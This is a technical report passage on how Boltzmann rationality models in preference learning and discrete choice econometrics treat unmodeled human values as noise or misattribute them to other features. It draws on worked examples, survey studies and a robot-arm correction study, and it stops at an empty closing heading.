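# How rationality models in preference learning absorb unmodeled values as noise

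## What a rationality model assumes, and where a missing value goes

Preference learning is the part of machine learning that infers what people want from what they choose. A household robot may learn from a person's demonstrations, and a chatbot from raters who say which of two answers they prefer. Economists have long made similar inferences, such as estimating what a faster commute is worth to people from how they travel to work. All of these need a reward function (economists call it a utility function), which gives each option a number for how much the person wants it. They also need a rationality model, which is an assumption about how those wants produce choices, including how people err. Because people don't choose the same way every time, the rationality model nearly always includes an error term. This term causes trouble when people act on an unmodeled value, meaning a consideration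 the learning system can't represent. The reward function then can't fully explain their choices, and the error term may absorb the difference, so that the system treats something the person cares about as a mistake.

Amartya Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, argued that nobody can tell whether a set of choices is consistent without referring to something outside the choices, such as objectives, values or norms. One of his examples, which Bossert and Suzumura (2008) quote and analyze in *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*, is a dinner guest who would like the last apple in the fruit basket but declines it because taking the last one is bad manners. If the basket had held two apples, the guest would have taken one. These choices appear contradictory because the guest prefers nothing to an apple when there is one apple, and an apple to nothing when there are two, which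 violates the standard consistency conditions of choice theory. The choices are consistent if we take the guest's manners into account.

Bossert and Suzumura show how to include manners in the model. They represent a norm as a list of pairs, each consisting of a menu and an option the norm forbids on that menu. A choice then counts as rational if the chosen option is at least as good as everything the norm allows. If the list forbids taking the apple from a basket of one, a single ranking that places having an apple above having nothing explains the choices at both dinners. They don't restrict where norms come from, so an analyst could make any behavior look rational by inventing a norm that forbids, on every menu, whatever the person didn't pick. The norm therefore has to come from knowledge of the person, which was Sen's point.

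A missing consideration can also be something a person knows. In another of Sen's examples, somebody accepts an invitation to tea from a distant acquaintance, but stays home when the acquaintance offers a choice of tea or cocaine. The person has learned something about the acquaintance from the added option.

### The Boltzmann model

Most learning systems allow for inconsistency in a simpler way. They assume that people are Boltzmann-rational, which means that a person chooses each option with probability proportional to exp(β × reward):

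P(i) = exp(β · r(i)) / Σⱼ exp(β · r(j))

Here r(i) is the reward of option i, and the sum runs over every option on the menu. Better options are likelier but not certain. The number β, the rationality coefficient, sets how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 all options are equally likely, and as β goes to infinity the best option takes all the probability. For two options the formula shortens to

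P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β · [r(A) − r(B)]))

and this is the Bradley–Terry model, the standard one for learning from pairwise comparisons. The formula has other names in other fields. Economists call it the logit, and *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) identifies the Boltzmann assumption with what psychologists call the Luce–Shepard choice rule.

A system learns a reward function by using the formula in reverse to infer rewards from choices. The logarithm of the odds of A against B equals β · [r(A) − r(B)], so if somebody picks A nine times in ten, that product is ln 9, or about 2.2. The choices determine only the product, so doubling every reward and halving β leaves every choice probability unchanged. For example, a person with β = 1 and a reward difference of 1 picks the better option 73% of the time, and so does a person with β = ½ and a reward difference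 of 2.

Economists met the same problem in their own models. Batley (2007), in *On ordinal utility, cardinal utility, and random utility*, shows that multiplying all utilities and errors by a common positive factor doesn't change the probabilities. In *The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model*, Fiebig, Keane and colleagues (2007) conclude that a consumer who chooses more randomly than another is observationally the same as one whose weights are all proportionally smaller. So "this person has a β of 2" means nothing until somebody fixes the scale of reward, for instance by setting the difference in taste between two particular meals at one unit.

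A person who never made mistakes would reveal only how they rank their options. Under the Boltzmann model, people do make mistakes, and how often they choose the worse option shows how much worse it is. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026), which studies how to infer the preferences of someone who is still learning a task, relies on this. Its guarantees for recovering the full reward function require the person's choices to give some sign of how they rank the inferior actions, as Boltzmann choices do. The paper also notes that the model describes a limited mind poorly, since a perfect Boltzmann chooser would have to know the exact reward of every action to err in the right proportions.

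The formula also has a more general defense. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) lists among its justifications the principle of maximum entropy, which is to assume as little as possible beyond what one knows. Suppose an analyst knows only how far a person's choices fall short of the best ones on average. Of all the probability distributions with that average shortfall, the Boltzmann distribution adds the least further information, and a larger shortfall means a lower β. This is a good reason to use the formula when errors have no known pattern, but an unmodeled value does produce a pattern, because it affects choices only when it is at stake. The paper also calls for alternatives to the formula, arguing in part that human motivation does not reduce to a utility function.

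Sen's guest shows what happens when an analyst uses the formula anyway. Suppose the analyst fits the model to the two dinners, with only apples (all equally good) and nothing as the possible outcomes. The best fit puts β · [r(apple) − r(nothing)] at about −0.35 and gives the guest's choice at each dinner a probability of only 59%. The model therefore describes a person with firm tastes and firm manners as choosing almost at random, with a slight dislike of apples.

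In *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions*, Lindner (2023) wrote that most methods for training AI systems with human feedback assumed people were noisily rational and unbiased, usually with a constant level of noise. Lindner called for models that vary with the person, the setting and the course of the interaction. Three years later, *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* still used Boltzmann choice for its general guarantees.

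### Two readings of the error term

The formula doesn't specify what the error is. Psychologists and economists arrived at much the same mathematics but interpreted the error differently, and it matters a good deal which interpretation is right in a given case.

The older answer places the randomness in the chooser. The psychologists Louis Thurstone, in 1927, and Duncan Luce, in 1959, built models of probabilistic choice and interpreted individual choice as inherently random, according to the background paper for the 2000 Nobel prize in economics, *The Scientific Contributions of James Heckman and Daniel McFadden* (2000). In Thurstone's version, a person draws a scale of values at random on each occasion and picks the option that ranks highest on it. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) presents a related idea, in which noise reflects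 a limited ability to tell options apart. For example, someone who can't distinguish two wines but has to name the better one will sometimes name the wrong one.

The economist Daniel McFadden placed the randomness in the analyst. In McFadden's model, as the Nobel paper sets it out, each person's utility for an option is a sum of two parts:

u = v + e

The first part, v, is the same for everybody with the same recorded characteristics, such as age and income. The second part, e, is specific to the individual. Neither part is random, and the person takes the option with the highest total. But the analyst cannot observe e, and so treats it as a random draw. If the draws are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, the choice probabilities have exactly the Boltzmann form, and β is inversely proportional to the standard deviation of e. On this account, a low β means that much of what moves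 people is missing from the data, not that they choose badly. Fiebig and colleagues likewise describe the error term as consumers' differing tastes for unmeasured product attributes.

The analyst may also not know what the chooser expected to happen. The econometrician Charles Manski specifies a set of expectations that people may plausibly hold, rather than assuming a single one, and studies how the inference about their preferences depends on that set.

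These two readings are formally interchangeable. McFadden (1976), in *Quantal Choice Analysis*, points out that one person who draws a new utility function before every choice produces the same probabilities as a population of people with fixed but different utility functions, each of whom chooses once. According to Batley, the economists who first stated the random utility model around 1960 meant it to describe a single person facing the same choice repeatedly, and McFadden recast it as a model of a population, which suited economists who were interested in markets and had market data.

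The change is harmless for predicting markets. A bus company that expects 30% of commuters to ride doesn't need to know whether every commuter is fickle or a fixed 30% like the bus. But the change matters a great deal for a system that acts on a person's behalf. If the error reflects the chooser's mistakes, then a person who picks the lower-scoring option has chosen wrongly, and a good assistant should choose the other one. If the error reflects what the analyst doesn't know, the person chose correctly and the assistant should have made the same choice.

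There is also reason to doubt that real tastes in the error term behave like the independent noise the formula requires. McFadden's illustration is a choice between a bicycle and a pony. Suppose people split evenly between them, and then a second bicycle is added that differs from the first only in color. If all three options score the same, the Boltzmann formula gives each a third, so the pony's share falls from a half to a third. One would expect half the people to keep choosing the pony and the other half to divide between the bicycles. The formula fails because the scores leave out people's taste for animals or machines, which affects both bicycles together.

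### A worked example

In a simple example, a person repeatedly chooses between two ready meals, A and B. Meal A always tastes better, by 1 unit, but in 30% of the choices it contains an ingredient that the person's religion forbids. The person never breaks this rule and makes no errors, so they pick A whenever the rule allows it, which is 70% of the time. The learning system records taste but has no variable for the rule.

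An analyst now fits the Boltzmann model, holding the taste difference at 1. The best fit is β = ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. Under this fit, the person always prefers A but chooses by mistake 30% of the time. The learned reward function has no penalty for breaking the rule, so an assistant that relies on it will always buy A to spare the person those mistakes. It will then be wrong in exactly the 30% of cases where the rule applies, which are presumably the ones the person minds most.

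This is absorption, in which the unmodeled value shows up as a lower β or a larger error term. It can't be detected from the records, because someone with no religion who picked the wrong meal at random three times in ten would leave the same 70 A's and 30 B's in a hundred choices. A low β might still be a sign that something is missing, and some roboticists estimate β for that purpose. The theorems on how far behavior can settle such questions are mostly discouraging.

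Suppose instead that the rule applies more often, in 60% of choices, so the person picks A only 40% of the time. Noise can no longer explain the choices, because adding noise can only bring the rate down to 50%. If the taste difference stays at +1, the best-fitting β is 0, and the person appears to choose at random. If the analyst instead holds β at 1 and fits the weight on taste, the weight is ln(0.4/0.6), about −0.41, and the person appears to prefer food that tastes worse.

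| Share of choices in which the rule applies | Share in which the person picks A | Fitted β, taste held at +1 | Fitted taste weight, β held at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 2.20 | 2.20 |
| 30% | 70% | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 40% | 0 | −0.41 |

The negative weight is an example of misattribution, where an unmodeled value shows up as a false weight on something the model does represent. An assistant that acted on this weight would always buy B, which would be wrong in the 40% of cases where the person could have had the better meal.

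The two right-hand columns agree in the first three rows because of the scale problem. When taste is the only feature, a small weight and a low β are equivalent. They have different effects once the model has a second feature. Suppose the system has already learned how much the person cares about price from purchases in which the rule never came up. If it now lowers only the weight on taste, it will wrongly conclude that this person would give up a good meal to save a few cents.

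A model can misattribute a value that doesn't prevail most of the time, as long as the value tends to occur together with something in the data. In the 30% case, suppose the system also records the color of A's package over a hundred choices. The package is red in 40 of them. Of the 30 choices in which the rule applies, 24 involve red packages and 6 do not. The person picks A in 16 of the 40 red cases and in 54 of the 60 others. With taste held at 1, the best fit now has β at about 2.2 and a weight of about −1.18 on red packaging.

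This model is better by the usual measures, since it fits the choices more closely and the person looks more rational, with β rising from 0.85 to 2.2. But the reward function now contains a dislike of red that the person does not have. The model also still absorbs some choices as noise, counting 22 as slips: the 6 in which the person obeyed the rule and the package was not red, and the 16 in which the person bought a permissible red package. An assistant that follows the fit gets those 22 wrong, down from 30, as long as the packaging stays the same. If the manufacturer switches to blue, the assistant goes back to always buying A and breaks the rule in all 30 cases.

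Such correlations are probably normal. *Dissecting the random component of utility* reviews a large body of empirical work and concludes that the random part of choice is unlikely to be independent of the part the analyst models, or to stay the same size across people, times and places.

Fixing β in advance makes misattribution more likely, because only the weights can then adjust to fit the mismatch. If the analyst in the first example had assumed a nearly faultless person, with β = 10, the estimated weight on taste would have been 0.085, when the true weight was 1. *Human irrationality* (2021) measured how much harm such an assumption can do when the model leaves out a bias. Its experiments inferred rewards from simulated people with various known irrationalities, both with the correct model of each irrationality and with a model that assumed everyone was Boltzmann-rational with β = 10.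 The harm from using the wrong model was much larger than the differences between irrationalities.

In one of its cases, a short-sighted person on a grid, who looks at most four steps ahead, heads for a nearby reward because the better one is out of view. A Boltzmann-rational person would take that route only if the nearby reward were worth almost as much as the distant one, so an analyst who assumes Boltzmann choice concludes that it is. Because the model leaves out short-sightedness, the analyst mistakes a planning error for a value.

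## Choice surveys: random choosers or people with unmeasured tastes

Economists and marketers encountered this problem long before machine learning researchers did. They often run choice surveys, in which people choose repeatedly between products, travel routes or policies that differ in a few listed attributes, such as price and speed. An analyst uses the answers to estimate a weight (coefficient) for each attribute, and everything else that influenced people's choices goes into the error term. The usual models are the logit, which is the Boltzmann formula, and the probit, which works the same way but assumes normally distributed errors.

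### What leaving out a variable does

In linear regression, leaving out a variable does little harm if it is unrelated to the remaining variables. Suppose an analyst predicts households' heating spending from the size of their homes, without data on how warm they like their rooms. If that taste is unrelated to home size, the estimated effect of home size is still right on average, though the predictions are less precise. In logit and probit models, the same omission also shrinks the estimated effect of every remaining variable toward zero. Cramer (2006), in *Robustness of Logit Analysis*, traces this to the analyst seeing only which option a person chose, not how strongly they preferred it.

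Take a commuter who chooses between two trains. In the probit model, the commuter takes the first train whenever

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + e > 0

Here x₁ is the difference in travel time, x₂ is the difference in crowding, w₁ and w₂ are the commuter's weights on them, and e is the error. As in the Boltzmann model, the choices don't fix the scale of the weights, and the convention in the probit model is to set the variance of e at 1. Now suppose the survey didn't record crowding. The term w₂x₂ then becomes part of the error. If it is normally distributed, independent of travel time and has variance σ², the combined error has variance 1 + σ². The analyst's software still assumes a variance of 1, so its estimate of the weight on time comes out as

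w₁ / √(1 + σ²)

With σ² = 3, this is exactly half the true weight. Every other weight in the model is also halved, which is equivalent to halving β. If one train is better by 1 on the recorded attributes and both are equally crowded, the commuter takes it 84% of the time, but the model without crowding predicts 69%.

The formula is exact for the probit because the sum of two independent normal terms is also normal. The logit assumes a slightly different error distribution, and adding an omitted variable changes the shape of that distribution as well as its spread. Cramer therefore ran simulations, each with 3,000 choices that depended equally on a recorded variable, an omitted one and a logit error. By the formula, the weight should have fallen from 1 to about 0.70, but over 100 runs it fell to 0.664 on average. It fell furthest below the prediction, to 0.606, when the omitted variable took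 only two values and split the sample in half. Many real values are also either present or absent, such as keeping a dietary rule.

Cramer also found that the average effect of the recorded variable was 0.129 whether or not the second variable was included. This effect is how much a small change in the recorded variable changes the probability of choosing an option, averaged across the whole sample. Omitting the second variable reduces the recorded variable's weight, but it also pulls the predicted probabilities toward one half, where they are most sensitive to small changes, and this makes up for the smaller weight. The econometrician Jeffrey Wooldridge had already proved the corresponding result for the probit.

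A railway can therefore estimate how many more passengers a faster train would attract without data on crowding, if crowding is unrelated to speed. But the model's predictions for each passenger become less informative. In one of Cramer's runs, the standard deviation of the predicted probabilities fell from 0.35 to 0.17, so people whose choices were quite predictable looked much closer to undecided.

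### When ratios survive

Economists often care more about the ratios between weights than the weights themselves. The weight on a minute of travel divided by the weight on a dollar gives a person's willingness to pay for a minute saved. If an omitted value is independent of everything in the model, it shrinks both weights by the same factor and the ratio doesn't change, but if it is correlated with travel time or cost, the ratio is wrong.

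Suppose commuters in the train example put a weight of −0.10 on each minute and −0.50 on each dollar, so an hour is worth $12 to them. They also dislike crowding, which the survey leaves out. In the first case, crowding is unrelated to time and price and contributes a variance of 3. In the second, slower trains are more crowded, so each extra minute brings an extra 0.05 of discomfort. The rest of the crowding is unrelated to time and price and again contributes a variance of 3.

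| What the analyst's model contains | Weight per minute | Weight per dollar | Implied value of an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time, price and crowding | −0.10 | −0.50 | $12 |
| Time and price; crowding unrelated to both | −0.05 | −0.25 | $12 |
| Time and price; slower trains more crowded | −0.075 | −0.25 | $18 |

In the last row, the model treats the part of the dislike of crowding that is unrelated to travel time as noise, which halves the weights as before. It misattributes the part that is correlated with travel time to a dislike of long journeys. A planner who relied on the $18 figure would pay too much for a faster train that was just as crowded.

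Linear regression weights are also biased when an omitted variable is correlated with the measured ones. Unlike linear regression weights, logit and probit weights shrink even when the omitted variable is uncorrelated with the measured ones, which makes them hard to compare across samples. If commuters in one city have smaller weights on time and money than those in another, they may care less about time and money, or they may care more about something the survey left out.

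### The case for random choosers

The same ambiguity arises between two people in one survey. A model that omits crowding will give smaller weights on every factor it includes to a commuter who cares a lot about crowding than to one who hardly cares. Economists call such differences scale heterogeneity. Hess and Train (2017), in *Correlation and Scale in Mixed Logit Models*, define it by how much the factors left out of a model affect each person's choices, relative to the factors in it. More commonly, it is described as some people choosing more randomly than others.

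Fiebig and colleagues set out to measure how much of the difference between consumers is of this kind. The standard way to let tastes differ was the mixed logit, which gives each person their own weights, drawn from a distribution across the population. (*MixDPO*, a 2026 paper on AI alignment, builds on the same model.) Analysts usually assumed that the distribution was normal, and often that a person's weights on different attributes were independent. The marketing scholar Jordan Louviere and several coauthors had argued that these assumptions described people poorly, and that people's weights differed mostly by a single factor that multiplied all of them.

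Fiebig and colleagues combined both ideas in what they called the generalized multinomial logit model. In this report's notation, person n has the weights

wₙ = βₙ · w + [γ + (1 − γ) · βₙ] · dₙ

Here w is the list of average weights and dₙ is the person's own deviation from it. βₙ multiplies all the average weights, so it acts as a personal rationality coefficient. It follows a lognormal distribution, which keeps it positive, and has an average of 1. γ, which lies between 0 and 1, sets how much βₙ also scales the deviations. If βₙ is 1 for everybody, the formula gives the mixed logit. If all the deviations are zero, it gives the scale model, in which people differ only in how randomly they choose.

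They fitted these models to ten surveys about genetic tests, cervical smear tests, mobile phones, pizza delivery, holidays and charge cards. Each survey had between 79 and 827 respondents, who made 4 to 32 choices each. By the Bayesian information criterion, which rewards fit and penalizes extra parameters, a model with scale heterogeneity did best in all ten surveys. The generalized model came first in seven. In the other three, the best was a scale model that also let people's tastes for each option as a whole vary. For mobile phones, a scale model with 17 parameters beat a mixed logit with 45.

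In one of the pizza surveys, 328 respondents each made 32 choices between delivery services that differed in up to 16 ways. Some followed very simple rules, with 24 always choosing the pizza with fresher ingredients and 27 always choosing the cheaper one. The listed attributes barely explained the choices of about a third of the respondents, and for many of them a coin toss predicted better than the mixed logit. The generalized model's improvement came from fitting both groups better, with a high βₙ for people with simple rules and a low one for people who seemed erratic.

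Scale alone accounted for 71% of the total improvement for mobile phones and 40% to 66% for the medical tests, but only 13% to 23% for pizza, holidays and charge cards. Fiebig and colleagues suggested that when options are more complex, people differ more in how randomly they choose. They called this preliminary, and their attempt to explain the differences in scale by task complexity and respondents' characteristics had little success.

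The third of respondents whose choices look erratic may have consistent tastes that the model misses. Suppose a respondent likes a thick crust on a gourmet pizza and a thin crust on a traditional one. If the survey combines crusts and styles evenly, this person will choose thick crusts half the time and gourmet pizzas half the time. A model that gives each attribute a separate weight will put both weights near zero, so the respondent will look like a random chooser despite having a firm, ordinary preference.

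### The reply

Hess and Rose (2012), in *Can scale and coefficient heterogeneity be separated in random coefficients models?*, accept that some people may well choose more randomly than others, but argue that models like these can't measure the difference. They start from the scale problem, which is that choices reveal only the product of β and the weights. When both vary across a population, the data can at best show how the product varies.

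A mixed logit can already represent anything a separate βₙ would add. A higher β scales up all of a person's weights together, so differences in β make the weights correlate across the population. A mixed logit that lets the weights correlate freely therefore captures these differences, along with every other reason tastes might correlate. Daniel McFadden and Kenneth Train had proved that a mixed logit can approximate any random utility model as closely as desired, provided the analyst chooses the right distribution for the weights.

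Hess and Rose argue that the models with scale fit better because they allowed a more flexible distribution of weights. Fiebig and colleagues' mixed logit had normally distributed weights, whereas their generalized model multiplied a normal variable by a lognormal one, which gives longer tails and an asymmetric shape. The better fit may only mean that real tastes aren't normally distributed.

Hess and Rose tested this on a Danish survey in which 2,197 people made 17,020 choices between two routes that differed in time and cost. They fitted models with and without a separate βₙ under several assumptions about the weights. If the weights are lognormal and can correlate freely, a separate βₙ can't make the distribution any more flexible, because the product of two lognormal variables is itself lognormal. The table gives the log-likelihood of each model, where values closer to zero mean a better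 fit.

| Assumption about the weights | Without a separate βₙ | With a separate βₙ | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, correlated | −9,654.0 | −9,347.3 | 306.7 |
| Lognormal, independent | −9,462.8 | −9,326.5 | 136.4 |
| Lognormal, correlated | −9,326.7 | −9,323.9 | 2.8 |

Adding βₙ greatly improves the fit with normal weights but barely improves it with correlated lognormal weights, and Hess and Rose attribute that small remaining gain to simulation error. An analyst who tried only normal weights could easily take the improvement as proof that people differ in how randomly they choose. Two other entries are nearly identical: −9,326.5 for independent tastes with differing β, and −9,326.7 for correlated tastes with the same β for everybody. These two models are mathematically the same, even though the first describes Danish travelers as differing in how randomly they choose and the second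 describes them as differing only in their tastes.

The choice between these explanations can matter for policy. Hess and Rose also fitted the pure scale model, in which everybody has the same relative tastes and only β differs. It fitted far better than a plain logit with identical weights for everybody, improving the log-likelihood by 1,121 points with one extra parameter. But the implied value of travel time fell from about 38 Danish kroner an hour to under 9. By the usual standards, an analyst would prefer the pure scale model, even though its account of what people want depends on an assumption that the analyst couldn't check with the survey data.

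Hess and Train extended the argument with an example about efficient appliances, which energy programs promote with rebates and cheap loans. Some buyers respond to any incentive, which raises the correlation between the weights on rebates and loans. Others dislike borrowing and want only the rebate, which lowers it. Differences in β between buyers also raise it. An analyst who finds a correlation of 0.3 cannot tell from the choices how much each cause contributed.

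The usual version of the generalized model avoids this difficulty only by assuming that the personal deviations are independent. With 16 attributes, there are 120 pairs of weights that might correlate. A full mixed logit estimates a correlation for each pair, while the usual generalized model has a single parameter for all 120, the spread of βₙ. Any real correlation between tastes will show up in that parameter, as far as a single parameter can capture it, so a significant estimate doesn't show that anybody is choosing at random.

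Hess (2026) shows in *Willingness-to-pay space and preference space* that assuming independent weights isn't neutral either. If an analyst treats the weights on time and cost as independent, the model implies that people who are more sensitive to cost put a lower price on their time. If the analyst instead treats the price people put on time as independent of their sensitivity to cost, the model implies that people who mind cost more also mind delay more, which is the pattern differences in β would produce.

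Hess also shows how easily a real difference in values can turn into a difference in scale. Suppose richer commuters mind losing a dollar half as much as poorer ones do, but mind losing a minute equally. An hour is then worth twice as many dollars to the richer commuters. If the analyst lets income affect the weight on cost, the model can capture this difference. But if the analyst instead lets income affect the number that multiplies all the weights, that number cancels out of every ratio of weights, and the model gives rich and poor commuters the same value of time. It can then represent the effect of income only as a difference in consistency.

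### What the reply leaves standing

The better fit in the ten surveys is real and can be useful. Fiebig and colleagues used their pizza models to predict what would happen if one service switched to fresh ingredients and charged $4 more. Both the mixed logit and the generalized model predicted that about half of customers would choose that service. Only the generalized model predicted that some people would almost certainly choose it (8%) and others almost certainly wouldn't (5%). This looks right, since 7.3% of respondents had always chosen fresh ingredients and 8.2% had always chosen the lower price. A pizza company planning its menu can use such a forecast without knowing why the other customers are hard to predict.

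Fiebig and colleagues also have some evidence that people really are inconsistent. They point out that in long surveys, a person will sometimes choose A over B and later choose B even though A has been improved, which fixed tastes for the listed attributes can't explain. But a reversal is as likely from someone who is nearly indifferent and makes few errors as from someone who has a clear preference and makes many, so reversals don't help separate β from the weights.

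Hess and Train allow only a modest conclusion from comparing a mixed logit with free correlations to a model in which β is the only source of correlation. If a test shows that the restriction doesn't make the fit worse, the data are compatible with differences in β being the only source, though a small survey might be too weak to show otherwise. In *Comparing Alternative Models of Heterogeneity in Consumer Choice Behavior*, Keane and Wasi (2012) made similar comparisons on ten data sets. According to Hess and Train, the tests often didn't reject the restrictions, but different models did best on different data sets.

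Methods that bring in other information are more promising. Hess and Rose recommend linking scale to something measurable about the person or the task, or combining the choices with a separate measurement, such as how engaged people were with the survey. A respondent who rushed through the questions is a more plausible random chooser than one who took care. But Hess and Rose warn that such measures may partly reflect something else. For example, people who care little about the listed attributes also have good reason to rush.

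### Different values reported as inconsistency

Some researchers have published the stronger conclusion anyway. Hess and Train collected statements from papers and reviewers' reports, including several claims that the generalized model can account for differences in taste and scale at once, while a mixed logit can't. Nine years later, Hess found that researchers were still misinterpreting related models in recent papers.

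In *Discrete choice models*, Davis, Burton and Kragt (2016) show how the mistake can hide a difference in values. They simulated two groups of 5,000 people choosing between options with four attributes. The first group cared about all four. The second cared only about the last two and chose more erratically. A standard test correctly rejected the hypothesis that both groups gave the attributes the same weights. But when Davis and colleagues allowed the groups to differ in scale, the test showed no sign of any other difference (p = 0.9995). An analyst would have wrongly concluded that the groups wanted the same things and differed only in consistency, with the second about a third as consistent as the first (a factor of 0.32).

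We could detect this mistake with more data, because the two groups' weights aren't really proportional. But suppose the second group had the same relative tastes as the first and also cared about something the survey didn't record. Its weights could then be exactly proportional to the first group's, and we couldn't tell whether the group was careless, however many more choices of the same kind we collected.

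In one survey, 52 members of fishing organizations in Chile picked the most and least important reasons for not monitoring their protected fishing grounds. Davis and colleagues fitted a model that sorted the respondents into a more and a less consistent group. The weights they reported for the more consistent group's choices of the most important reason made the fishers appear to have a clear ranking. But that group was only a quarter of the sample. For the other three quarters, the model showed little beyond a dislike of one of the seven reasons.

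Davis and colleagues then reviewed 15 papers that had used models of this type. Most reported that one group was more or less consistent than another, and none examined whether its conclusions still held for the less consistent group. The journal version, *Scale Heterogeneity and Its Implications for Discrete Choice Analysis*, also gives examples of authors who made this mistake. The effect may often be small, since the conclusions barely changed when Davis and colleagues re-estimated three of the studies. However, their check only shows whether an inconsistent group's weights are distinguishable from zero, and a group that cares about something the survey left out could pass or fail it.

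## A robot arm corrected for something it has no feature for

An economist who mistakes a value for inconsistency can fit another model later, but a robot learning from the person next to it has to decide immediately how to respond to behavior it can't explain. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) studied this problem in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, using a seven-jointed robot arm that carried a cup of coffee over a table. People either guided the arm through a whole movement (a demonstration) or pushed it while it moved on its own (a correction). Sometimes they did so for a reason the robot couldn't represent, such as keeping the cup upright or away from their body.

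The robot describes every path by a few features, which are quantities its designers chose in advance. In most of the experiments there were three: how efficiently the arm moves, how far the cup is from the table, and how close it comes to a laptop. Roboticists often work with costs, which are rewards with the sign reversed. The cost of a path is a weighted sum of its features, w · Φ(path), and the Boltzmann model becomes

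P(path) ∝ exp(−β · w · Φ(path))

### β as a sign that something is missing

Most earlier methods fixed β in advance. Bobu and colleagues had the robot estimate β together with the weights and called the estimate situational confidence. If β is high for some set of weights, those weights explain the person's behavior well. If it is low for every set, the robot probably lacks a feature that matters to the person. As in McFadden's reading of the error term, a low β is treated as a shortcoming of the model rather than of the person.

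Bobu and colleagues fixed the scale of β by requiring the squared weights to add up to 1, so the weights represent only how much each feature matters relative to the others.

For demonstrations, the robot considered 19 sets of weights and nine values of β from 0.01 to 100. It began with all 171 combinations equally likely and updated their probabilities by Bayes' rule after each demonstration. The Boltzmann formula compares the person's path with every path they could have taken. There are too many of these to compute, so the researchers used a sample of 1,500.

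The first test used three demonstrations, one at a time. A computer-generated path that kept the cup as close to the table as possible gave the correct weights and the highest β. A real person's attempt at the same task gave the correct weights with a lower β. The third path was also computer-generated and perfect, but it was meant to keep the cup away from the person's body, and the robot had no feature for that. The robot inferred the lowest values of β, at which a demonstration gives no reason to prefer one set of weights over another, so its belief spread almost evenly over all 19 sets.

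### Twelve people demonstrate

Bobu and colleagues then recruited 12 people to move the arm from a cupboard shelf to just above a table, passing a laptop on the way. When the aim was to avoid the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations gave the correct weights with a high β. The other two came too close to the laptop. All 12 together still gave the correct weights, but the most likely β was about 1, compared with 100 for one of the good demonstrations alone.

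When the aim was to keep the cup away from the body, no set of weights was clearly more probable than the others, and β was low. Combining the 12 demonstrations moved even more of the probability to the lowest values of β, as the researchers had hoped.

The method failed when people had the same aim but started from a different position. Some of their paths happened to avoid the laptop too, and from one of these the robot inferred, with a high β, that the person cared only about avoiding the laptop. Other people took the shortest route that avoided their body and ignored the laptop, and their demonstrations gave a low β. With all 12 demonstrations combined, β was lower than when people really were avoiding the laptop, but avoiding the laptop was still the most likely explanation.

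This is misattribution, as with the shopper who seemed to dislike red packaging, so a high β doesn't show that the robot has understood the correction. Bobu and colleagues consider the inference reasonable because a robot that avoids the laptop would also do what the person wanted, but that holds only while the laptop stays where it is. If somebody moves it to the other side of the table, the robot may carry the coffee past the person.

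In the remaining test, the robot did have a feature for distance from the table, and people tried to keep the cup low, but the robot couldn't clearly infer the weights from a single demonstration. The feature adds up the distance over the whole path, so the best path drops straight to the table and stays just above it, but most people lowered the cup gradually. From all 12 demonstrations together, the robot inferred the correct weights with a fairly high β. But people may also have wanted a smooth movement, in which case the robot treated part of what they wanted as noise.

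### Learning from a push

Corrections need a faster method, because the robot has to respond while the person is still pushing. The robot first calculates how the push would bend its planned path and what feature values the bent path would have. It then finds the smallest push that would have produced the same feature values, and compares the two:

β = k / (2λ · (‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²))

Here u is the actual push, u* is the smallest sufficient one, k is the number of dimensions of the push, and λ sets how much the model assumes people mind effort. The difference in the denominator is wasted effort. Suppose two pushes bring the cup 5 cm closer to the table, and the smallest sufficient push has a squared size of 4. One push goes almost straight down and has a squared size of 4.5, so it wastes 0.5. The other goes mostly sideways and has a squared size of 9, so it wastes 5 and its β is a tenth as high.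 Someone who only wanted the cup lower would be unlikely to push sideways, so the person who did was probably trying to change something else.

The robot next turns β into a probability p that its features can explain the push. To make this possible, the researchers collected pushes whose purpose they knew, because they had told people what to correct. They recorded which values of β came from pushes the robot had a feature for and which came from the others. The robot then updates its weights:

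new w = old w − α · p · (Φ(bent path) − Φ(planned path))

The number α sets the step size. Earlier methods used the same rule with p fixed at 1, which amounts to assuming that the robot has a feature for everything people might correct. If α is 1 and a push reduces the distance from the table by 0.5, the earlier rule raises the weight on staying near the table by 0.5. With p = 0.05, the weight rises by only 0.025.

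Bobu and colleagues illustrate the difference with a robot arm that holds a cup and can adjust only the weight it gives to distance from the table. A person either pushes the arm down to bring the cup closer to the table or turns it to hold the cup upright.

| | The person wants the cup lower | The person wants the cup upright |
|---|---|---|
| β fixed | Learns the correct weight | Learns false weights on distance from the table, and its path oscillates |
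| β estimated | Learns the correct weight | Learns almost nothing, and its path stays smooth |

The oscillation happens because turning the cup also moves the arm up or down a little, and the robot with a fixed β treats each of these movements as a request about height. The robot with an estimated β avoids this mistake, but it doesn't learn to hold the cup upright either.

### The user study of corrections

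To check the estimate of β, the researchers had 12 more people make single corrections to the cup's height, its angle or its distance from the person. The robot didn't learn during this test. The researchers then calculated what β would have been if the robot had different subsets of the features. It was significantly higher when the robot had a feature for what the person was correcting (p = 0.0017). Corrections for a missing feature still noticeably changed the features the robot did have, so a robot that learns from every correction will learn false weights.

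In the main study, 12 participants, 10 of them with a technical background, corrected a robot that learned as they pushed. It either carried the cup too high or held it at the wrong angle. For each fault, the robot had the relevant feature in one task and lacked it in the other. Everybody tried both learning methods without knowing how they worked. The researchers showed participants the path to teach so everyone had the same goal.

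When the robot lacked the feature, estimating β gave significantly lower regret (p = 0.001), meaning that the features of the robot's path were closer to those of the ideal path. The weights also moved around less during learning (p = 0.0025). When the robot had the feature, neither measure differed significantly between the methods, so estimating β seems to have done little harm in that case.

The questionnaire results are more mixed. With the estimated β, participants reported less unintended learning, such as having to undo their own corrections (p = 0.0046). Their ratings did not differ significantly on whether the robot did the task the way they wanted (p = 0.35) or understood how they wanted it done (p = 0.46). This is roughly what one would expect, since the method keeps the robot from learning the wrong thing from a correction but doesn't teach it what the person wanted.

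### What to do with an unexplained correction

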